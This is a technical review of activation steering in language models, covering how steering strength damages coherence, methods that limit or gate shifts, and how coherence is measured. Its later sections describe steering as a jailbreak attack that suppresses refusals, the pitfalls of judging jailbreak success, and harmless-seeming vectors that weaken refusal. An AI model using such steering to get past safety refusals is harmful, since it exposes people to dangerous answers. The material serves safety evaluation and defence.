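The rule treats steps of equal length as equally damaging in every direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that models are far more sensitive in some directions than in others. They estimated how sharply the loss on a chosen next token curves as the steering vector changes. In 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the curvature in the most sensitive direction was 50 to 3,727 times that in the least sensitive one. The effect of curvature on the loss grows with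 the square of the step's length, so a step in the most sensitive direction has as much effect as one 7 to 61 times as long in the least sensitive direction.

The loss in these tests was the probability of a word that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, so the figures don't measure coherence directly. But Azizi and colleagues attribute the sensitivity mainly to the layers after the shift, which also produce the rest of the text.

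The minimal-shift rule can do much more damage than necessary, as a small example shows. Suppose the toxicity classifier has weights (0.4, 0.3), so that ‖w‖ = 0.5, and the logit has to fall by 7.6. The rule moves the activation by 15.2 units, −12.2 in the first coordinate and −9.1 in the second. Suppose also that damage equals the square of the second movement plus 100 times the square of the first. The rule's shift then does about 14,900 units of damage. Moving only the second coordinate gives the same classifier probability and does about 640 units of damage, 23 times less, even though the activation moves farther, by 25.3 units.

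An operator could choose the shift δ to minimise estimated damage instead of length. If the damage is δᵀHδ, where H is a positive definite matrix, the best direction is H⁻¹w instead of w, and the strength still has a formula. Estimating H for ordinary text at every steered layer is the hard part.

The shifts also add up. A reply of 150 tokens steered at 20 layers can receive 3,000 shifts, each the shortest possible for its layer and token. Even a single shift can be very large, as in RAPTOR's runs, where one target required a shift of at least 249 units.

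### The next token as strength grows

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses the damage in a model simple enough to give exact results. The vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping concepts, and each context contains words from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other. The model gives each context a vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and reproduces the training data's probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the mean vector of contexts with the target concept minus the mean vector of contexts without it.

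For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after contexts with the concept minus its average log probability after the others. Steering with strength α then multiplies the token's probability by

e^(αM(z)),

and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose that after a neutral context the next word is "table" with probability 90%, "glad" with 9% and "ecstatic" with 1%, while after a joyful context the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. Steering the neutral context towards joy gives these probabilities:

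| Strength α | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Joyful words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 58% | 33% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 26% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 100% |

A strength of 1 reproduces the joyful context exactly, and higher strengths extrapolate beyond the data. As strength increases, "glad" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" overtakes it. A token's probability rises only while its M(z) is above the average for the tokens the model is currently likely to choose, and that average rises with α. Most tokens therefore peak and then decline, and only those with the highest M(z) keep rising.

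As the strength increases, the total probability of the target concept never falls and follows a roughly S-shaped curve. Between strengths of 2 and 6 in the example, the score on a measure that only counts joyful words would keep improving, while the model loses nearly all its choice of words.

The paper measures the overall cost by cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on the training data. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

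½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M(z) over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Very weak steering therefore costs almost nothing, and doubling a small strength quadruples the cost. This supports short shifts along a given direction, but V depends on the direction, so it doesn't support choosing the direction by length.

Steering necessarily worsens predictions of text that the unsteered model already predicts perfectly. The paper concludes that steering necessarily worsens overall performance, but a steered reply can still be better for the operator's purpose.

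The paper also proves that in real models, which add many layers and normalisation, extreme steering leaves only the steering direction in the final activation. Each later layer normalises its input, so what it adds to the activation stays bounded while the steering vector's share grows with strength. The final normalisation then removes the activation's length. If the operator steers every token position, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

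### Tests on real models

The same paper tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. As steering strength increased, most concept-related tokens became more likely and then less likely, while a few came to dominate. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

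The S-shaped curve for the concept appeared in most cases, but not all. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token, so the text degenerated without expressing the concept. These experiments steered along the difference of means, as the theory assumes, but the result for extreme steering strength holds for any fixed direction, including a classifier's weights.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the concept and the quality of the answer separately. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's preference, and their sum gives its "utility", meaning how likely it is to produce a valid answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose almost linearly with strength and then flattened, while utility was highest near zero and fell as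 steering grew stronger in either direction. Scaling up changes to the models' weights gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't limited to adding a vector. However, utility falls when a model moves to a good third answer as well as when it writes nonsense.

Their explanation is that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that later layers learned to process. Two other experiments fit this idea. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that text became incoherent sooner when steering towards unusual personas, such as an evil one, than when steering towards neutral behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that steering along a curve fitted through natural activations gave outputs closer to ordinary ones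 than steering in a straight line. The minimal-shift rule always moves activations in a straight line at each layer.

### A budget for quality

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* turns its results into a two-step procedure. The operator first finds α*, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability or that the output stops depending on the prompt. Among the strengths up to α*, the operator then solves

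maximise concept presence subject to quality loss ≤ budget,

where the quality loss could be the increase in cross-entropy.

The minimal-shift rule has no term for text quality. It selects the shortest shift that reaches the target, with no limit on how long that shift can be.

An operator could compute each strength from the classifier and cap it at α*. But one limit may not suit every prompt, because the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context. Cross-entropy on general web text may also miss damage that occurs only in replies about the steered concept.

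### Keeping activations in their normal range

A limit can also come from the activations themselves. *In-Distribution Steering* (IDS) uses the activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour. In the simplest version, μ is their average and ε is the distance from μ that contains 95% of them. The steered activation must satisfy

‖h + αv − μ‖² ≤ ε².

Expanding the square gives

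aα² + bα + c ≤ 0,

with a = ‖v‖², b = 2v·(h − μ) and c = ‖h − μ‖² − ε². The permitted strengths lie between the two roots,

α = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac))/(2a).

If v points towards the desired behaviour, IDS uses the larger root, the strongest shift that stays in range. If b² − 4ac is negative, the line along v misses the range, so IDS uses −b/(2a), which brings the activation as close to the range as possible.

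Plain distance ignores that activations vary more in some directions than in others. The full method therefore compresses the activations to the main directions that account for 40% of their variance and measures the Mahalanobis distance there, which corrects for the spread in each direction. The constraint is still quadratic in α. IDS also skips layers where the steering vector separates the training examples poorly.

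The method doesn't constrain movement in the directions it discards. Keeping activations in their normal range also doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 directions in which activations vary most with the 15 directions the model is most sensitive to, and found that they overlapped no more than random sets of directions do.

#### Results for longer text

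The paper compares IDS with MERA and CAA in six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. In this comparison, MERA moves activations along the difference of means to a fixed threshold, so it closely resembles the minimal-shift rule. For single-token answers, the average score was 0.38 for IDS and 0.32 for MERA, where 1 means that steering corrected every response that lacked the desired behaviour. The averages over the six models for replies of up to 150 tokens are below, with perplexity in brackets.

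| Behaviour | IDS | MERA | CAA, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing details | 0.25 (4.5) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.06 (4.2) |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.52 (3.9) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.05 (3.6) |
| Accepting harmful requests | 0.86 (5.8) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.84 (5.1) |

IDS and MERA did about equally well on the first two behaviours. On the third, MERA's text often collapsed, in one case into repetitions of the word "here". A fixed coefficient nearly matched IDS on the third behaviour, with lower perplexity, but had almost no effect on the other two. A small change in the coefficient could change the results a lot. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut the score for accepting harmful requests from 0.73 to 0.05.

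The paper attributes MERA's collapse to large shifts that accumulate over layers and tokens. That is plausible, since single-token answers were damaged much less, but the size of the shifts can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity was 3.9 for immediate rewards and 18.1 for harmful requests, although MERA's average coefficient was 0.28 for both. The two steering vectors may differ in length, and the model may be more sensitive to one of them.

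The comparison also put MERA at a disadvantage, because its threshold was calibrated only on spam detection instead of on each task with the option to abstain. The results are therefore good evidence that IDS avoids collapse with one group of settings, but they don't show that a well-calibrated threshold would fail.

### Weakening steering on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier gives every activation a score, even when the input has nothing to do with its training data. A truthfulness classifier's score can therefore lead to a large shift on a maths problem. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that weakens steering on such inputs. Its method, COBRAS, treats activations as points on a sphere, so steering changes their direction but not their length.

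The gate compares the prompt's last activation with the examples used to set up the steering. It gives the prompt a high support score if the activation lies close to both the desired and the undesired examples, with weights that come from the fitted steering method. It then ranks the score against those of held-out prompts of the intended kind. If r is the share of these reference prompts with better support, COBRAS multiplies the steering strength by

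g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)),

where the operator chooses p. With p = 0.8, a prompt at r = 0.7 gets full steering, one at 0.9 gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. The factor stays the same for the whole reply.

Dalili and colleagues set up steering on TruthfulQA and then tested Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems and exam questions as well. The figures are percentages.

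| Method | Truthful and informative | Maths | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with gate | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |
| CAA without gate | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA with a simpler gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |

Ungated steering almost destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems. The gate restored it by switching steering off or nearly off on those problems, but lowered truthfulness by about three points. On prompts that resemble the training data, the gate leaves the full shift in place, however large it is. It would also weaken steering on toxic prompts unlike those in the training data, where the operator may need it.

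The damage also depends on the gate's setting. The simpler gate uses only the distance to nearby undesired examples. A small change in its cut-off, from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile, reduced maths accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. With the support gate, accuracy fell more gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

Using the classifier's boundary to decide which tokens to steer is less reliable. Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama 3.3 70B, activations from neutral prompts, including exam questions, fell near or below the boundary for honesty. Moving those tokens to a fixed honest position reduced the model's general abilities. Reflection, which hardly moves tokens near the boundary, preserved these abilities better.

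### When the target lies beyond the normal range

Take the toxicity classifier with ‖w‖ = 0.5 and an activation at logit 3. A target of 0.0001 requires a shift of −24.4. Measured from the classifier's boundary, the activation lies at 6 along the toxicity vector, and suppose that it also lies 6 units away from the harmless average in a perpendicular direction. Let the harmless average be at −6 along the toxicity vector, with 95% of harmless activations within 10 units of it. The simple version of the IDS constraint is then

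(12 + α)² + 6² ≤ 10²,

which permits shifts from −20 to −4. The target lies outside this range, so the operator has to give up something.

| Approach | Shift | Final probability | Distance from harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the target | −24.4 | 0.0001 | 13.8 |
| Cap the shift | −20 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| Halve the shift with a gate | −12.2 | 0.043 | 6.0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0.953 | 13.4 |

Shifting the activation far enough to reach the target probability pushes it past the range of the harmless examples. Capping the shift keeps the activation within that range but leaves the probability nine times higher than the target. Not steering avoids the damage but leaves the toxicity in place, so it makes sense only if the operator can block the reply in some other way.

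The unsteered activation is also outside the harmless range, at a distance of 13.4, yet the model can write fluent toxic text from it. Distance from the harmless examples therefore doesn't by itself predict incoherence.

The simplest solution may be a milder target. A target of 0.01 needs a shift of −15.2, which leaves the activation 6.8 units from the harmless average. IDS would still shift the activation by −20, because it always moves it to the edge of the range. If the perpendicular distance were 12 instead of 6, no shift along the toxicity vector would bring the activation into range, and IDS would stop at −12, the point closest to the harmless average.

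### Measuring coherence

All these methods need a way to detect damaged text, and perplexity can miss it. Suppose a reply has 20 ordinary tokens, each with probability 0.1, and then repeats a phrase for 80 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Its perplexity is 1.7, which is much better than the 10 it would have if every token were like the first 20. A short stock reply can also be very predictable without answering the question. GCAV-Output's perplexity also rose or fell depending on whether the calculation included the prompt.

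Izawa and colleagues compared several measures while steering Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas. A language model scored coherence from 0 to 100. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence fell much faster when they steered towards the personas. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely but still imperfectly.

Standard benchmarks were no better at detecting the problem. Accuracy on exam questions changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. An exam answer can be a single letter, so errors have little chance to accumulate. Scores on an instruction-following test fell, but only after coherence had collapsed.

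A language-model judge's scores depend on its instructions. Izawa and colleagues' definition of coherence includes the absence of hallucinations, so steering towards hallucination lowers the coherence score even if the text stays fluent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* used a judge instructed to accept any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and the apparent success rose early and then dipped. Stricter instructions removed most of the false rise.

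Repetition needs its own measure, and Dalili and colleagues use the share of two-word sequences in a reply that are distinct. This share can stay high even when the text is badly damaged. On Falcon 7B, CAA increased perplexity from 15 to 76, while the share fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. A very short reply can also get a perfect score because it has no room for repetition.

Some repetition appears only across the turns of a conversation. Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards honesty over five turns and counted sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn. The judge rated all three steering methods about as coherent as the honest unsteered model, but the fixed coefficient caused the most repetition. With the reflection method, repetition stayed close to the unsteered level.

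## Attack strength and side effects on safety

The methods that steer a model away from toxic text can also steer it away from refusing harmful requests. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, which introduced the minimal-shift rule in 2024, reports that on open models of that time, automatic settings raised the rate of useful harmful answers by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered the rate of language flaws by up to 20 points, compared with hand-set ones. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, still treats the choice of strength as decisive for such attacks. The danger these figures represent depends on what the researchers counted as a success.

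### Why a missing refusal is not a success

The simplest test searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. The 2024 paper's average success rate of 99.14% across seven open models was measured with this test. Garbled text also counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. This is a particular problem for steering, because very strong steering garbles the text. Measured success can therefore stay high while the replies become useless.

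In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the error for attacks that change only the prompt by comparing the phrase test with a language-model judge that scores how useful a reply is. One attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase test and 2.7% by the judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

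They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without any attack. Every request got at least one reply that passed the phrase test, but only 50% got one that the judge counted as a success, and about 42% got one that counted as a success on an informal reading by hand. Repetition magnifies the effect of the phrase test's errors. If 1% of replies are garbled, the chance of at least one garbled reply in 100 independent attempts is 63%.

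Human labels show a similar gap. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a dataset of 330 replies with no explicit refusals. Human graders judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful attacks, while a perfect refusal detector would have counted all 330 as successes. Mu also tested six automatic evaluators. The best one wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failed attacks in this dataset, but more than a third of the replies accepted by a widely used one were failures.

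### Usefulness and language flaws

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an evaluator that gives refusals a score of zero. For other replies, a judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, from 1 to 5, and the score is

(s + c − 2)/8.

A convincing but completely vague reply, with c = 5 and s = 1, scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues require more than 0.5, so they would count it as a failure.

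Language flaws alone are a poor measure of an attack, because a polite refusal has none. A usefulness score can also hide damage if the judge credits fragments of an answer in otherwise broken text. Even reporting both rates doesn't settle how many replies are both useful and free of flaws. If 90% are useful and 20% have language flaws, that share could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. It is better to report the share directly, because attack strength depends on both usefulness and coherence.

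*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that getting past a model's refusals often makes its answers less useful, but an assessor shouldn't assume that this will always happen. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt-based attacks on newer models and found that the average loss of benchmark performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

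### What automatic settings change for an assessor

Steering requires access to the model's weights and activations, which users of a hosted chat service do not have. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can already try steering it with fixed coefficients or retrain it to stop refusing. Choosing the strength and layers automatically therefore shortens the search for a working attack but doesn't give attackers a new kind of access.

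Setting steering strength and layers from a classifier's probabilities could reduce the work of safety testing. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open models against nine attacks that alter weights or activations, using 40 trials per model-attack pair to find good settings. Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release against retraining by an attacker.

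According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), success rates for attacks on a model's weights and activations can predict, and conservatively estimate, the success of new prompt-based attacks. But a failed steering attack with automatically chosen strength and layers is weak evidence of safety, since another steering direction might have worked.

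### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

Steering can unintentionally weaken refusal, even when its strength adapts to the input. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models towards answering in JSON, a standard data format. They set the strength separately for each activation, so that the steered activation reached the average position of prompts that asked for JSON. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered also rose, from 0% to 11.5%.

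In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found similar effects when they steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. The success rate of simple attacks rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait and model. Their judge classed incomprehensible replies separately, so these did not count as successes.

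Much of the variation depended on the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed against this direction made attacks more successful. Under one simple attack, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, but the smallest showed no clear relation. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors typically shrank the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, so the known refusal direction explains only part of the effect.

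### Learning which part of the vector to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn the direction to remove instead of taking it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. If v is the steering vector and r the learned direction, with length 1, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r,

which they then stretch to the original length of v. They start with a random r and adjust it using three measurements:

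- **Safety.** On harmful requests, steering should not make refusal words less likely in the first four tokens of the reply.
- **Intended effect.** On prompts about the trait, next-token probabilities under the corrected vector must stay close to those under the original one, over 16 tokens.
- **False refusals.** On harmless requests that sound harmful, refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

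The safety loss is the sum of p log(p/q) over the refusal words, where p is a word's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. If steering cuts the probability of "cannot" from 0.6 to 0.3, that word adds 0.42 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.8, the word adds −0.17. Training therefore favors a corrected vector that makes refusals more likely than they were without steering.

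The other two measurements act as constraints. The training minimises

L(safety) + λ₁(L(effect) − ε) + λ₂L(false refusal),

where ε is the permitted change in the intended effect. If the vector breaks a constraint, the weight λ₁ or λ₂ on that constraint rises, and if the vector satisfies it, the weight falls towards zero. Li and Kasneci therefore don't have to find the right balance by hand, but they still choose ε by trial. The method doesn't guarantee the best possible direction or that the final vector meets both constraints exactly.

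### How much safety the correction restores

In the main tests, Li and Kasneci steered three models towards accepting correction, seeking power and being aware that they are language models. They tried plain harmful requests and six attacks, three of which they had not used in training, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

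| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The paper describes the worst case for Qwen2.5 7B as an increase of more than 63%, but 63.5% is the attack success rate under steering, which is 20 points above the worst case without steering. The paper also says that corrected steering never raises attack success by more than 5 points, but this is true only of averages over the three traits. When the researchers steered Llama more strongly towards accepting correction, one attack succeeded 12.5 points more often with the corrected vector than without steering, and 47.2 points more often with the original vector.

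On average, the corrected vectors changed the intended trait 105% as much as the original vectors did in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

A vector for shorter replies is a cleaner test of harmless steering than one for power-seeking. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points compared with no steering. The corrected vector lowered it by 12.3 points compared with no steering and shortened replies about as much as the original did.

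Li and Kasneci also tested steering without the constraints, using Llama and the vector for accepting correction. The figures are changes from the unsteered model. Attack success and false refusals are in percentage points, and the trait is in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Version | Attack success | Intended trait | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
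| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| No limit on change in effect | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Attack success is lowest with neither constraint, but the model then refuses so many harmless requests that it is of little use. Using both constraints prevents this and raises attack success by only about two points.

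#### Is the safety cost really separate?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. The correction takes away little of the steering effect, which supports this, but the separation isn't complete. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 14B, loosening the limit on the change in effect moved attack success from 2.7 points below the unsteered rate to 4.0 points below, but reduced the gain in the trait from 1.5 to 0.7.

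The direction to remove also differs between traits, with cosine similarities between the learned directions ranging from 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of three learned directions from a vector for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) cut the vector's effect on attack success from +10.6 to +4.7 points. Removing a direction trained for that vector lowered the effect to −5.5 points. An operator would therefore need to train a correction for each steering vector. Training one took about 90 minutes to two hours on one graphics processor.

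The correction may do more than remove a harmful part of the vector. In the Qwen models, both adding and subtracting the corrected vectors often made attacks less successful than they were without steering. If the vectors only changed one linear refusal score, reversing their sign would reverse the effect. Steering may disrupt the attacks in some other way, but this is only a guess.

StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so steering that damages the model's text could also look like better safety. On exam questions, mathematics, instruction-following and trivia, models steered with the corrected vectors mostly scored within a few points of those steered with the original vectors. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the lower StrongREJECT scores, but these tests don't measure the quality of replies to the attack prompts.

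### Does a target for one concept protect another?

A target probability restricts only the classifier it applies to, but the shift α used to reach it also changes a second classifier's logit by α‖w₂‖cos φ, where w₂ is the second classifier's weight vector and φ is the angle between the two directions. A stricter target for one concept can therefore do more damage to another. Suppose that steering towards formality needs a shift of 15.2, and that a refusal classifier has ‖w₂‖ = 0.5 and a cosine of −0.2 with the formality vector. The refusal logit then falls by 1.5, which would lower a refusal probability of 0.73 to 0.37. A stricter formality target that needs a shift of 24.4 would lower it to 0.19.

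Side effects also go well beyond refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) reports changes in other areas as well as the effect on the target behaviour. Steering against refusal often made models worse at judging simple moral questions, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views to the right in some cases and to the left in others. The researchers had already discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, so passing that check doesn't rule out side effects.

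An operator could add a constraint that the refusal classifier's logit must not fall, using the same approach as for steering several concepts at once. In the example, the shortest shift that meets both conditions is 15.5 units, only 2% longer than without the constraint. But the constraint guarantees only that this classifier's logit won't fall at the steered layer. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this idea. They removed the refusal direction from a steering vector, which also stops the vector from changing a linear refusal score, but most of the effect on attack success remained.

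*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that directions that suppress safety refusals have little effect on refusals in general contexts. A classifier trained on one kind of refusal could therefore miss changes in the other. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model itself against attacks before release, and again whenever the vector, layers or strength change.
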